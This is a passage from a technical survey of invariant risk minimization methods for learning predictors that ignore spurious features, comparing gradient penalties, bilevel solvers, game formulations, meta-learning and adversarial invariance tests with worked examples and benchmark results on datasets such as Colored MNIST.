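
If the relation between the target and the inputs is polynomial of degree p rather than linear, a similar bound holds, but the required number of environments grows as the p-th power of the number of inputs.

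ERM needs a comparable amount of data to approach its own best predictor, but in these problems that predictor uses the spurious features. Under covariate shift, in contrast, the frequencies of the inputs differ between environments while the average target for each input stays the same. ERM and IRM then both learn the correct predictor if every environment covers all the inputs and the candidates include that predictor. IRM's constraint requires little extra data in this case, because the correct predictor already has the lowest risk and only has to pass the test itself.

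Ahuja and colleagues tested this on four versions of Colored MNIST, using 1,000 to 60,000 training images. In the covariate-shift version, they colored the digits at random without flipping any labels, then mostly kept images whose color matched the label. Color still predicts the label but adds nothing once one knows the digit. ERM and IRM had similar test errors in this version, and neither was consistently better.

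IRM did better than ERM in the other three versions, including the original. In the hardest, the color depends on whether the label was flipped. ERM's error there was about 70%, and IRM's was 45%, only slightly better than guessing.

### Networks that fit the training labels

The scale identity also implies that a good fit makes the penalty small. Rescaling cannot save more risk than the predictor has, so under squared loss the squared gradient is at most 4·E[f²]·R^e(f). Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove a more general version. Suppose the derivative of the risk with respect to w changes by at most K times the change in w. If the total training risk is at most δ, then in every environment

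squared gradient ≤ 2·K·δ

To see why, let g be the derivative. Moving w by −g/K lowers the risk by at least g²/(2K). The risk cannot fall below zero, so g²/(2K) is at most the current risk.

This bound holds whether the predictor relies on stable features, spurious features or memorized examples. Color alone gives the wrong label for 15% of the training images in Colored MNIST, so a network can reach a risk near zero only by memorizing, which large networks often have the capacity to do.

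Lin and colleagues prove that any model with zero loss on every training example solves both exact IRM and IRMv1. No classifier can improve on zero risk, so the constraint holds and all the gradients are zero. The objective then has the same minimizers as ERM. Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, but the bound above covers models with loss close to zero.

This also happened in a network trained with ERM on 10,000 or 20,000 Colored MNIST images. As the network learned to use color, an invariance penalty that was measured but not applied rose, and so did the number of test images whose predicted label could change if the color changed. The penalty then fell to zero as the network memorized the labels, but color still affected the predictions for 60% to 70% of the test images. The penalty reached zero sooner in larger networks and with fewer training images.

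Training with the penalty only partly solved this problem. The penalties of IRMv1 and two related methods also fell to zero, with 20% to 40% of the predictions still sensitive to color. Test accuracy depended heavily on the number of training images:

| Training images | ERM | IRMv1 | Bayesian IRM | Trained without color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10.8% | 67.5% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| 20,000 | 13.6% | 58.7% | 67.0% | 69.5% |
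| 10,000 | 18.2% | 35.6% | 66.4% | 67.0% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 26.2% | 60.0% | 64.2% |

Lin and colleagues proposed Bayesian IRM as a remedy. It estimates a posterior distribution over classifiers rather than a single best one, weighting each classifier by how well it explains the data and by a prior preference for small coefficients. It fits one shared posterior to the pooled data and one to each environment's data. The penalty measures how much better an environment's own posterior fits its data than the shared posterior does. To save time, the method approximates each environment's posterior by taking one gradient step from the shared one. Training took 1.5 times as long as IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, and 1.1 times as long with a larger network on another dataset.

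Simpler ways of preventing memorization did not work as well. With 10,000 images, IRMv1 had a training accuracy of 86.4% and a test accuracy of 35.6%. Ten times the usual weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small, lowered training accuracy to 65.3% and raised test accuracy to 49.8%. Adding early stopping raised test accuracy to 50.7%, which is still chance level.

The theory behind Bayesian IRM is weaker than these results. Lin and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, its penalty vanishes for features that are not spurious, but they do not prove the converse, that a vanishing penalty rules out spurious features. For example, if Φ encoded every training label, one shared classifier could still fit all the environments.

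### Extrapolating the penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis try to make the penalty stricter by adding imaginary environments that differ more than the real ones. The idea comes from risk extrapolation (REx), an earlier method that combines the risks of the training environments using weights that sum to 1 but can be negative. With two environments, the weights could be 2 and −1. Because the risk is linear in the data distribution, this combination represents the risk in an environment beyond the observed range.

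The squared gradient is not linear in the distribution, so Yoshida and Slavakis first replace it with the average squared gradient of individual examples:

J^e = E[ (∇_w ℓ(w·Φ(X), Y))² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

The maximum version penalizes the largest combination of the J^e that the allowed weights can produce. With weights of 2 and −1, this is twice the larger J minus the smaller one. The variance version penalizes the sum of the J^e plus a multiple of their variance.

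With the replacement, the penalty J^e is the squared mean gradient plus the variance of the gradient across examples. This variance is the same bias that comes from squaring the gradient of a one-example batch. With noisy labels, it makes J^e positive even for the invariant predictor. In the two-bit problem with 25% digit noise and half the squared error as the loss, J^e is 0.1875 for the invariant rule 0.5·X1 and 0 for the zero predictor. A large λ can therefore push the outputs toward zero even with unlimited data.

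Yoshida and Slavakis tested both versions on a linear problem in which the target has five causes and five effects. The two training environments differed in the noise scale of the inputs, and they made the environments increasingly similar. The table gives the mean squared error in the coefficients on the causes, each of which should be 1.

| Noise scales in training | IRMv1 | Variance version | Maximum version |
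|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.15 | 1.01 |

The maximum version reduced IRMv1's error by 72% in the middle setting. But in the last setting, all three methods did worse than setting the coefficients on the causes to zero, which gives an error of exactly 1. Extrapolation can enlarge a difference between environments, but this helps only if the difference is reliable.

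On Colored MNIST with ResNet-18, a standard image network, accuracy was 64.7% for IRMv1, 66.8% for the maximum version and 68.1% for the variance version. The averages over four image datasets were 68.2%, 68.0% and 69.3%, in the same order. Yoshida and Slavakis think the maximum version is harder to train in large networks because the environment with the largest J can change abruptly from step to step.

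Their measurements over the last 50 epochs on Colored MNIST are also evidence against using the penalty to compare models. IRMv1 had brought its training penalty close to zero. The networks trained with the new penalties had higher values of the same IRMv1 penalty but did better at test time.

### The penalty as total variation

Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, relate the penalty to total variation, a measure of how much a function changes over its whole domain. They treat the environment as acting on the risk through the classifier w, so the average squared gradient across environments is a squared form of total variation. This assumes that the environment affects w but is uncorrelated with Φ, which is close to what IRM is supposed to achieve.

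In practice, the change replaces the average squared gradient with the square of the average absolute gradient. If the gradients in two environments are both 0.2, each penalty is 0.04. If the gradients are 0.4 and 0, the original penalty doubles to 0.08, while the new one stays at 0.04. The new penalty is therefore less sensitive to a large violation in a single environment. With finitely many environments, though, both penalties are zero in exactly the same cases, so the change does not exclude any of the non-invariant predictors that have zero IRMv1 penalty.

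In a house-price task, Lai and Wang trained on houses built from 1900 to 1950, with each decade as an environment, and tested on houses built in the next 50 years. The new penalty reduced the test error from 0.817 to 0.442, but ERM had an error of 0.441. In a task of recognizing smiles in celebrity photographs, where smiling was correlated with gender in the training data, the new penalty raised accuracy from 82.5% to 83.5%, compared with 64.0% for ERM.

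Lai and Wang also prove that no fixed λ makes the objective equivalent to minimizing the out-of-distribution risk in general, so λ has to depend on Φ. When the average gradient is not zero, the required value is

λ = (worst risk − average risk) / penalty

where the worst risk is over all the environments one cares about. This shows that a suitable λ exists, but computing it requires the very quantity that IRM is meant to control.

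*Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025) proposes learning λ during training. A second model takes the parameters of Φ as input and outputs λ. This model is trained to increase the penalty term, while Φ is trained to reduce the whole objective. The paper reports better results than the earlier total-variation methods in most of its tests.

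The procedure provably converges when step k has length 1/k^p, with p greater than 1. The parameters can then travel only a finite total distance, so they must settle somewhere, but not necessarily at a solution of the problem.

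## Solving the two-level problem directly

Toyota and Fukumizu's guarantees apply to exact solutions of the two-level problem, which is a reason to try solving it instead of replacing it. Yoshida and Naganuma point out that most variants of IRM turn the two levels into one. A few, however, keep an inner optimization over classifiers.

General methods for two-level problems assume that each Φ has one best classifier, which the outer level then uses. IRM doesn't meet this assumption, because it requires a single w to be optimal in several environments at once, and for most Φ no such w exists. IRM solvers therefore change the problem before optimizing, and their exactness depends on both the change and the optimization.

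### Derivatives of the best classifier

Changing Φ affects the outer loss directly, by changing the features, and indirectly, by changing which classifier is best. *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues, 2023) calls the derivative of the best classifier with respect to the outer variables the "implicit gradient". There are two common ways to compute this gradient.

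Suppose the feature is c·X, the classifier multiplies it by w, and E[X²] and E[X·Y] are both 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient with respect to w is c²·w − c, so the best w is 1/c. Implicit differentiation sets this gradient to zero and differentiates the equation with respect to c:

2c·w + c²·(dw/dc) − 1 = 0

At c = 1 and w = 1, this gives dw/dc = −1. The calculation doesn't depend on how one found the solution. With many weights, dividing by c² becomes solving a system of equations with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the inner loss. A classifier with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so people approximate its inverse, for example with a truncated series or a multiple of the identity matrix. The formula also assumes that the inner training has converged.

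Unrolling runs K gradient steps on the inner problem and differentiates through them. In the example, one step of size 0.1 from w = 1 gives a derivative of −0.1, a tenth of the correct value. Ten steps give −0.65 and 50 steps give −0.995. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) explains that when the inner problem has already converged, unrolling K steps is equivalent to keeping K terms of the series for the inverse Hessian. Backpropagation has to store every step, so memory use grows with K.

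More steps can also make the derivative less accurate for a while. Starting from w = 5, its error grows from 1 before any steps to 2.8 after ten steps, then falls to 0.2 after 50. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) analyzes this temporary increase. Large networks may need many steps before the error falls again. In one image task in *Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization* (2024), the inner training had not converged after 100 steps.

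Another approach avoids the implicit gradient by requiring that the risk of w be no higher than the lowest risk achievable on the same features. The excess-risk penalty in IRMv2 has this form. Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues note in their tutorial that such methods can handle inner problems with several solutions, but that they had not yet worked on large problems that require random batches.

### Environments as players in a game

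In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja and colleagues give each environment its own classifier. Every environment has to predict with the average of all the classifiers, applied to shared features. With two environments, the first one chooses

w¹ ∈ argmin R¹(½·(w + w²)∘Φ) over w

and the second does the same with the roles swapped. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. The outer level looks for the Φ and equilibrium with the lowest total risk.

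Their Theorem 1 states that the average classifiers at equilibrium are exactly the classifiers that are optimal in every environment. It requires the set of permitted classifiers to be closed under addition and under multiplication by numbers. Suppose there are two environments and some permitted classifier w′ has a lower risk than the average in the first. The first environment can then switch its classifier to 2w′ − w², where w² is the second environment's classifier. This makes the average equal to w′, so the original choices were not an equilibrium. Conversely, if the average is already optimal in every environment, no environment can lower its risk by switching, because the new average would be another permitted classifier.

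Linear classifiers satisfy the closure condition, but neural networks of a fixed size generally don't, since adding two of them can require a larger network. The theorem also doesn't establish that an equilibrium exists. Theorem 3 shows that one always exists for linear classifiers with bounded coefficients and a convex loss. With these bounds, the average is guaranteed to be invariant only if every player's coefficients lie strictly inside them.

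Theorem 2 suggests that one can skip learning Φ and play the game on the raw input if the whole input is already invariant. The theorem considers smooth, invertible representations and a very large class of classifiers, and it assumes that an invariant predictor exists. The input must be invariant because an invertible Φ discards nothing. Colored MNIST does not meet this condition, because color predicts the label more reliably in one training environment than in the other. The theorem gives no reason to expect the game on raw pixels to succeed there.

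### Oscillating players

In practice, each environment takes a gradient step instead of finding its best response. One version, F-IRM, uses the raw input. The other, V-IRM, also learns Φ and repeats these steps:

1. Update Φ with a gradient step on the total risk, holding the classifiers fixed.
2. Let each environment in turn take a gradient step on its own classifier, using its own data and the current average.
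3. Recompute the average.

Step 1 leaves out the implicit gradient because it does not account for how the classifiers will respond to the new features. Ahuja and colleagues knew of no method guaranteed to reach an equilibrium of this kind of game.

Their training did not settle down. On Colored Fashion MNIST, which shows clothing instead of digits, the training accuracy of F-IRM swung between about 88% and 75%. The classifier for the environment where color is more reliable kept strengthening the link between color and label, and the other classifier kept weakening it. Sometimes their uses of color canceled out, and sometimes one dominated. The researchers stopped training at a point of low accuracy, using a threshold they chose from the accuracy plot. Theorem 1 does not apply to the result because it is a selected point in a cycle.

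The table gives test accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over ten runs:

| Task | ERM | IRMv1 | F-IRM | V-IRM | No spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 10.5 | 62.8 ± 9.6 | 59.9 ± 2.7 | 49.1 ± 3.4 | 71.4 |
| Colored Fashion MNIST | 22.5 | 55.3 ± 12.4 | 69.3 ± 5.8 | 70.2 ± 1.5 | 74.7 |
| Colored Desprites (simple shapes) | 10.0 | 51.8 ± 6.0 | 48.6 ± 3.1 | 50.0 ± 0.2 | 67.0 |
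| Fashion MNIST with noise patches | 20.1 | 63.9 ± 11.0 | 62.0 ± 2.0 | 61.5 ± 0.5 | 74.7 |

The games clearly outperform IRMv1 only on Colored Fashion MNIST, although their results vary less between runs on every task. On Colored Desprites, all three methods do about as well as guessing. With noise patches, whose position predicts the label in training, F-IRM had a training accuracy of 51.5% and a test accuracy of 62.0%. A network that ignored the patches would do equally well in training and testing, so F-IRM probably learned to predict the opposite of the label that the patch's position indicates. IRMv1 shows the same pattern.

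The smaller batches that Zhang and colleagues recommend also made IRM-Game more consistent on Colored MNIST. The gap between its best and worst color rates fell from 8.8 points to 1.7, and its average accuracy rose two points to 67.7%. *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) adapts the turn-taking procedure to language models, and *FL Games* (2022) adapts it to data that stay with separate participants.

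### A linear game that converges

*Linear Regression Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar, 2020) proves convergence for a simpler game. Two players, one for each environment, choose coefficients for the raw inputs, and the prediction uses the sum of their coefficients. If the environments have different least-squares solutions, no equilibrium exists, because each player keeps undoing the other's correction. An equilibrium does exist if every coefficient is limited to between −W and W.

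Suppose an input is uncorrelated with the others, and its best coefficient is 0.5 in one environment and −0.5 in the other. One player moves to W and the other to −W, so their coefficients cancel and the game drops the input. If the best coefficients are 0.3 and 0.5, the players' coefficients sum to the smaller one, 0.3. The proof assumes that every input whose best coefficient differs between environments is uncorrelated with all the others, and that both least-squares solutions lie within the bounds. Under these assumptions, the players reach the equilibrium by taking turns at ordinary least squares. The number of turns is at most 2W divided by the smallest difference between the two environments' coefficients.

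An experiment with one cause and one effect of the target violates the condition on correlations, but the game still found coefficients of 0.95 and 0.05, close to the correct 1 and 0. IRMv1 found 0.63 and 0.44, and ERM found 0.34 and 0.67.

This success depends on the choice of environments. The noise in Y had variance 0.04 in one environment and 4 in the other. If the effect is a noisy copy of Y, as in the three-variable problem, least squares in the low-noise environment gives coefficients of 0.96 on X1 and 0.04 on X2. Solving for the equilibrium shows that the game returns that regression. With s = 10 and s = 20, it would return 0.09 and 0.91, almost the same as ERM. The bounds guarantee that the game has an equilibrium, but the equilibrium need not be invariant.

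### Meta-learned IRM

*Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* adapts MAML, an algorithm that trains a network to learn new tasks quickly. Starting from network weights θ, each round of the method, meta-IRM, works as follows:

1. For each environment i, take a trial gradient step on its risk, θ_i = θ − α·∇R^i(θ).
2. Measure the risk of θ_i in other environments.
3. Add up these risks, plus λ times their standard deviation, and update the original θ to reduce the total.

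The last step differentiates through the trial step. By the chain rule, the gradient of R^j(θ_i) with respect to θ is

(I − α·H_i)·∇R^j(θ_i)

where I is the identity matrix and H_i is the Hessian of R^i at θ. For small α, the risk after the trial step is approximately

R^j(θ) − α·∇R^i(θ)·∇R^j(θ)

Training therefore favors weights at which a step that improves predictions in one environment also improves them in the others. If color predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, a step that makes the model more confident in color to fit the first can worsen its predictions in the second.

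The paper presents meta-IRM as a way to solve the original two-level problem without IRMv1's linear classifier. Meta-IRM matches that problem only loosely, because the trial step changes the whole network rather than only the classifier, and one step does not find the best classifier. To support the comparison, the paper reports that the features before and after the trial step are very similar in the lower layers and less similar in the classifier.

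The objective also differs from exact IRM. In the three-variable problem, with α = 0.01 and λ = 0, the solution that minimizes it has coefficients of 0.07 on X1 and 0.96 on X2, so it relies on X2 about as much as ERM does. The standard-deviation term does not favor the causal rule either, because that rule's risk differs between environments (10 and 20).

On images, however, meta-IRM did much better than IRMv1, especially with little data:

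| Task | IRMv1, test | Meta-IRM, test |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 66.9% | 70.4% |
| Colored MNIST, half the training images | 58.5% | 68.3% |
| Colored MNIST, ten classes | 58.6% | 73.4% |
| Color and a corner patch both spurious | 13.4% | 54.5% |
| PunctuatedSST-2, 25% label flips | 62.0% | 62.2% |
| PunctuatedSST-2, no label flips | 67.4% | 73.0% |

The researchers tested the method on Colored MNIST with parts removed. Test accuracy fell to 13.6% when the trial step and the measurement used the same environment, so judging each step on different data is essential. Accuracy fell to 59.1% when they ignored the Hessian term. Without the standard-deviation term, it was 64.2%, lower than IRMv1's, so the method's advantage over IRMv1 depends on a term that is not part of the IRM problem.

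In the task with two spurious features, color disagrees with the label 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other, and these rates are reversed for the patch. At test, each feature disagrees with the label 90% of the time. The paper attributes IRMv1's failure to having too many spurious features for the number of environments.

Exact IRM would fail here too. Let Φ keep the digit class and the number of spurious features that suggest label 1, which can be 0, 1 or 2. Before considering the digit, the odds in favor of label 1 in each training environment are 9 × 4 = 36 to 1 if both features suggest it and 1 to 1 if they disagree. This representation is therefore invariant across the training environments. The best classifier on it makes the same predictions as the ideal ERM solution, so no predictor has a lower training risk. With perfect digit recognition, its test accuracy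 would be 14.5%, close to IRMv1's 13.4%. Meta-IRM scores higher because it does not solve the exact problem, but its 54.5% is only slightly better than guessing.

Better environments can raise test accuracy as much as a better solver. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) reports Colored MNIST test accuracies of 66.8% for IRM with the usual color rates of 0.1 and 0.2, 70.5% for meta-IRM, and 72.2% for IRM with rates of 0.2 and 0.8. The last setting is much easier, though. If the two environments are equally large, color agrees with the label only half the time in the pooled data, so it is of little use for prediction even under ERM.

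### Averaging separately trained classifiers

Players in an IRM game can hold very different classifiers, as long as the average works. In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang and colleagues look for a single classifier that all environments share. They first consider training one classifier to its optimum in each environment and averaging the results:

w^e(Φ) ∈ argmin R^e(w∘Φ) over w, for each environment e

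w*(Φ) = the average of the w^e(Φ)

The outer level then chooses Φ to minimize the total risk of w*∘Φ. Training in each environment does not depend on the other environments, unlike in a game.

Averaging produces one classifier even when the environments have different optimal classifiers. If Φ keeps both inputs in the three-variable problem, the two regressions average to coefficients of 0.07 and 0.93, which are optimal in neither environment. Their total risk is 1.876, compared with 1.875 for ERM and 30 for the causal rule, so the outer level would select features much like ERM's. Zhang and colleagues saw the same problem on Colored MNIST, where the gradients of the environments' risks at the averaged classifier stayed large throughout training.

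Their method, BLOC-IRM, therefore brings back a gradient penalty in the outer objective:

minimize Σ [ R^e(w*∘Φ) + λ·‖∇_w R^e(w*∘Φ)‖² ] over Φ

In the example, the derivatives with respect to the coefficient on X2 are 0.48 and −0.91 at the averaged classifier, which gives a total penalty of 1.05. If Φ keeps only X1, the separate classifiers are identical and the penalty is zero. The penalty covers every weight of the classifier, so it is stricter than IRMv1's test of a single multiplier.

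Each training round has three steps:

1. Update each environment's classifier with one gradient step on its own risk.
2. Average the classifiers, and replace each of them with the average.
3. Update Φ on the outer objective, differentiating through step 1, with λ = 1,000,000.

This is unrolling with K = 1, so the classifiers are not at their optimum when Φ changes. All the classifiers start each new round at the same point, so if they take plain gradient steps of equal size, averaging them is the same as taking one step on the average risk, which is ordinary ERM training for w. (This is only approximate on Colored MNIST, where the steps use Adam, which rescales them separately for each environment.) BLOC-IRM is therefore close to IRMv0, which trains Φ and w together on the risk and the penalty. The main difference is that in BLOC-IRM the penalty does not directly change w.

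### Results of BLOC-IRM

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets with artificial spurious features. Colored Object adds misleading colors to objects from photographs. CIFAR-MNIST pairs pictures of birds and planes with the digits 0 and 1, and the digit is the spurious feature. The table gives the average accuracy in percent over 19 test environments:

| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | IRM-Game | Bayesian IRM | BLOC-IRM |
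|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 49.19 | 68.33 | 67.73 | 68.71 | 69.47 |
| Colored Fashion MNIST | 49.77 | 68.76 | 67.49 | 68.64 | 69.43 |
| Colored Object | 41.11 | 64.42 | 62.88 | 65.11 | 65.97 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | 40.39 | 61.49 | 60.44 | 62.99 | 63.69 |

BLOC-IRM has the highest accuracy on all four, but it leads IRMv1 by only 0.7 to 2.2 points and Bayesian IRM by less than one point. On CIFAR-MNIST, its gap between the best and worst environments is 4.9 points, compared with 7.2 for IRMv1. On Colored Object, its gap is 4.1 points, which is about the same as IRMv1's and larger than Bayesian IRM's 3.3.

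The method's penalty seems to matter more than its two-level structure. Replacing that penalty with IRMv1's reduced accuracy on Colored MNIST from 69.47% to 67.14%, which is lower than IRMv1's own accuracy. Using the penalties from REx and Fishr gave 62.71% and 63.25%, although both methods score above 68% in their usual single-level form.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the colored digits at the noise rates for which Kamath and colleagues show that scalar IRM chooses the wrong rule. IRMv1's accuracy averaged 76.9%, well below ERM's 83.1%, and differed by 27.7 points between its best and worst environments. BLOC-IRM averaged 84.2%, with a gap of 11.0 points, compared with 13.8 for ERM. BLOC-IRM therefore avoids IRMv1's drop in accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues concede that its advantage over ERM is small. Accuracy is also an indirect measure here, because in the two-bit version it does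 not distinguish the right rule from the wrong one.

### Enforcing the optimality condition

*Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (Alesiani, Yu and Niepert, 2023) replaces the inner search with the condition that ∇_w R^e(w∘Φ) is zero in every environment. As with the penalty in BLOC-IRM, a zero gradient guarantees an optimal w only if the risk is convex in w.

Alesiani and colleagues enforce the condition with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a problem into parts and gradually brings their solutions into agreement. For each environment, the method updates a separate copy of the classifier to reduce its risk, its distance from the shared classifier and its gradient. It then averages the copies and keeps a running total of each copy's gradient and remaining difference from the shared classifier. These totals feed into the next update, so a violation is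 penalized more heavily the longer it persists, whereas a fixed penalty can leave a small violation in place. They also adapt the method to environments that arrive one after another, and note that ADMM has no general convergence guarantee for this problem.

Newer two-level solvers mostly address other problems. *Provably Faster Algorithms for Bilevel Optimization via Without-Replacement Sampling* (2024) includes a test called "invariant risk minimization", but the test uses repeated noisy measurements of each input and has no separate environments. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) is closer to IRM. It trains a linear classifier at the lower level and gives different weights to groups of examples at both levels. Its algorithm uses only first derivatives and limits how far the lower level can be from its optimum. IRM's constraint could similarly limit the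 excess risk in each environment. However, the paper's lower level finds one classifier for a weighted mix of groups, and that classifier need not be optimal for any single group.

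## Enforcing invariance for arbitrary classifiers

Exact IRM compares w with every other function of the features, but a gradient penalty or a trained inner classifier covers only one family of functions. Kamath and colleagues end their analysis of scalar IRM by calling for practical algorithms that handle nonlinear classifiers. One starting point is the equivalent condition on the averages of Y given Φ(X), which involves no classifier.

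### Listing every representation

If there are only finitely many possible inputs, Φ matters only through how it groups them. One could therefore solve exact IRM by brute force:

1. List every way of dividing the inputs into groups.
2. Compute the average label of each group in each environment.
3. Keep the groupings in which every group has the same average in all environments.
4. Among these, choose the one whose averages predict the training labels best.

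Computing the average for every subset of inputs first saves work, because the same group appears in many groupings. Kamath and colleagues do this for the two-bit environments, where the four inputs have 15 nonempty subsets (and, coincidentally, 15 groupings). Only four of the pairs and the full set have averages that do not depend on the color noise. These five subsets can form three complete groupings.

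The number of groupings of n inputs is the Bell number B(n). To count the groupings of n + 1 inputs, consider the group that contains the last input. If k of the other inputs lie outside that group, there are C(n, k) ways to choose them and B(k) ways to group them, so

B(n + 1) = Σ C(n, k)·B(k), summing over k from 0 to n

with B(0) = 1. For four inputs this gives 1 + 3 + 6 + 5 = 15.

| Possible inputs | Nonempty subsets | Groupings |
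|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 15 |
| 9 | 511 | 21,147 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 |
| 16 | 65,535 | 10,480,142,147 |

Four yes-or-no variables give only sixteen possible inputs, but a black-and-white image of 14 by 14 pixels has about 10⁵⁹ possible values, which is too many to list, let alone group.

### A predictor that knows the environment

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, replace the list with a comparison between two neural networks. One predicts Y from Φ(X) alone. The other also receives the environment label. Let L_i be the lowest loss achievable without the label and L_e the lowest loss with it. Φ is then trained to minimize

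L_i + λ·h(L_i − L_e)

where h is an increasing function, such as the gap itself.

With the label, a predictor can use a separate classifier in each environment. If w is the best single classifier on the pooled data and p_e is the share of the data from environment e, the gap is

L_i − L_e = Σ p_e·[ R^e(w∘Φ) − min R^e(w′∘Φ) ]

where the minimum is over all classifiers w′. No term can be negative, so the gap is zero exactly when w is optimal in every environment, which is the constraint in exact IRM. The gap is also the excess-risk penalty of IRMv2, with neural networks in place of linear classifiers.

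Chang and colleagues reach the same condition through entropy. Under cross-entropy loss, L_i is the uncertainty about Y given Φ(X), and L_e is the uncertainty given both Φ(X) and the environment. The two losses are equal exactly when the environment adds no information about Y once Φ(X) is known.

This argument assumes that both predictors are optimal. In practice, training alternates gradient steps between the networks, and a poorly trained environment-aware predictor makes the gap look too small. The gap is zero if Φ(X) reveals the environment, or if both predictors memorize the training labels.

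Chang and colleagues illustrate the condition with three binary variables. X1 causes Y, and Y matches X1 90% of the time. X2 is an effect of Y and matches it 90% of the time. X1 equals 1 in 50% of cases in one environment and 60% in the other. This small difference is enough to show that X2 alone violates the condition, because the probability that Y is 1 when X2 is 1 rises from 0.9 in the first environment to 0.926 in the second. The resulting gap is only about 0.001, compared with a loss of 0.32.

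However, the pair (X1, X2) has no gap, because the environments differ only in the frequency of X1, and once X1 is known, neither Y nor its effect X2 depends on the environment. The pair predicts Y better than X1 alone, so the objective would keep X2 unless something else limited the number of features. Excluding X2 requires environments in which the relation between Y and X2 changes.

### Finding the words behind a prediction

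Chang and colleagues used the method to select rationales, short pieces of a text that are enough to predict its label. Φ masks all the other words. In one experiment, they split 25,000 movie reviews into two environments and put a comma or a period at the start of each sentence. The punctuation matched the review's label 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, but 10% and 30% of the time at test time.

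| Method | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Test rationales with added punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the invariance term | 78.9% | 72.3% | 78.2% |
| Invariant Rationalization | 86.7% | 87.1% | 0% |

The researchers chose the settings on validation reviews in which the punctuation was uninformative. Both methods had this advantage, but the results don't show how well one could choose λ from the training environments alone.

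The other experiment used beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, aroma and palate. A beer with a good aroma often has a good palate, so a method can predict the aroma rating from words about the palate. Chang and colleagues built two training environments that differed in how well the other ratings predicted the target rating. They then compared 20-word rationales with human annotations using the F1 score, which combines the share of selected words that were annotated with the share of annotated words that were selected.

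| Rating | Without the invariance term | Three-player baseline | Invariant Rationalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 12.3 | 14.5 | 53.5 |
| Aroma | 34.3 | 35.8 | 42.6 |
| Palate | 21.6 | 22.6 | 48.0 |

The baseline also penalizes leaving informative words out of the rationale. Invariant Rationalization had the best score in eight of nine comparisons across three lengths. Its validation accuracy was close to the baseline's, so the difference would not have been visible from accuracy alone. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) applies the same three networks to biased labels for toxic language.

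### Adversarial test functions

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, test a predictor g with a second function f^e in each environment. Their estimator, FAIR, solves

min over g, max over all f^e: Σ E[ ℓ(Y, g(X)) ] + γ·Σ E[ (Y − g(X))·f^e(X) − ½·f^e(X)² ]

where both sums run over the environments and γ is the penalty weight. Each f^e may use only the input variables that g uses.

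To solve the inner problem, let m^e be the average of Y in environment e given those variables. At any fixed values of the variables, the expression in the penalty averages to (m^e − g)·f^e − ½·(f^e)². This is largest when f^e = m^e − g, so the penalty becomes

½·Σ E[ (g(X) − m^e(X))² ]

The penalty is zero only if g equals the average of Y in every environment, which is the exact invariance condition. If f^e could use all the variables, the penalty would measure g's distance from the best predictor on the whole input, and the method would reduce to ERM.

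If f^e were restricted to multiples of g, the test would reduce to the scalar test. With half the squared error as the loss, the penalty would then equal the squared gradient of IRMv1 divided by 2·E[g²]. Allowing unrestricted test functions makes the test stricter. For example, in the two-bit problem with 10% digit noise and training color noise of 20% and 25%, the wrong rule that passes the scalar test has a FAIR penalty of 0.0077.

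Under this loss, FAIR and the environment-aware comparison minimize the same quantity. For any fixed set of variables, the best g is the ordinary regression on the pooled data, whatever γ is, and the objective equals L_i + γ·(L_i − L_e). The penalty therefore only affects which variables g uses. In the same two-bit problem, the objective is 0.311 + 0.00098·γ with both bits and 0.36 with the digit alone, so the minimizer ignores the color bit once γ exceeds about 50. No value of λ leads IRMv1 to the invariant rule. Gu and colleagues suggest values of γ such as 36 for causal discovery, which would be too small here.

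### What FAIR guarantees

Let S* be the set of variables in the correct invariant rule. Gu and colleagues' main condition is that, for any set of variables S, if adding S to S* would change the pooled prediction, then the average of Y given S must differ between at least two environments. Two environments can be enough to satisfy this, even with many variables.

Under this condition and standard regularity assumptions, the exact solution of the FAIR problem converges to the correct rule. With enough data, it converges about as fast as an ordinary neural network regression that uses only S*. The theorem requires γ to be at least eight times the largest ratio between the bias that a set of variables causes and its variation across environments, which is about 400 in the two-bit example.

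S* can include variables that do not cause Y. If the environments intervene on the inputs but not on Y, S* consists of the direct causes of Y, any direct effects of Y that the interventions leave unaffected, and the other direct causes of those effects. Gu and colleagues call the variables in this set "pragmatic direct causes". In Chang and colleagues' binary example, the set includes X2.

FAIR handles nonlinear relations by using neural networks for both g and f^e. Gu and colleagues tested this on a physical device in which light passes through two polarizing filters. They looked for the direct causes of an infrared sensor reading among 11 variables, using 1,000 examples from each of two environments. The direct causes are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. Brightness has a roughly linear effect, but the amount of light that gets through depends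 on the squared cosine of the difference between the angles.

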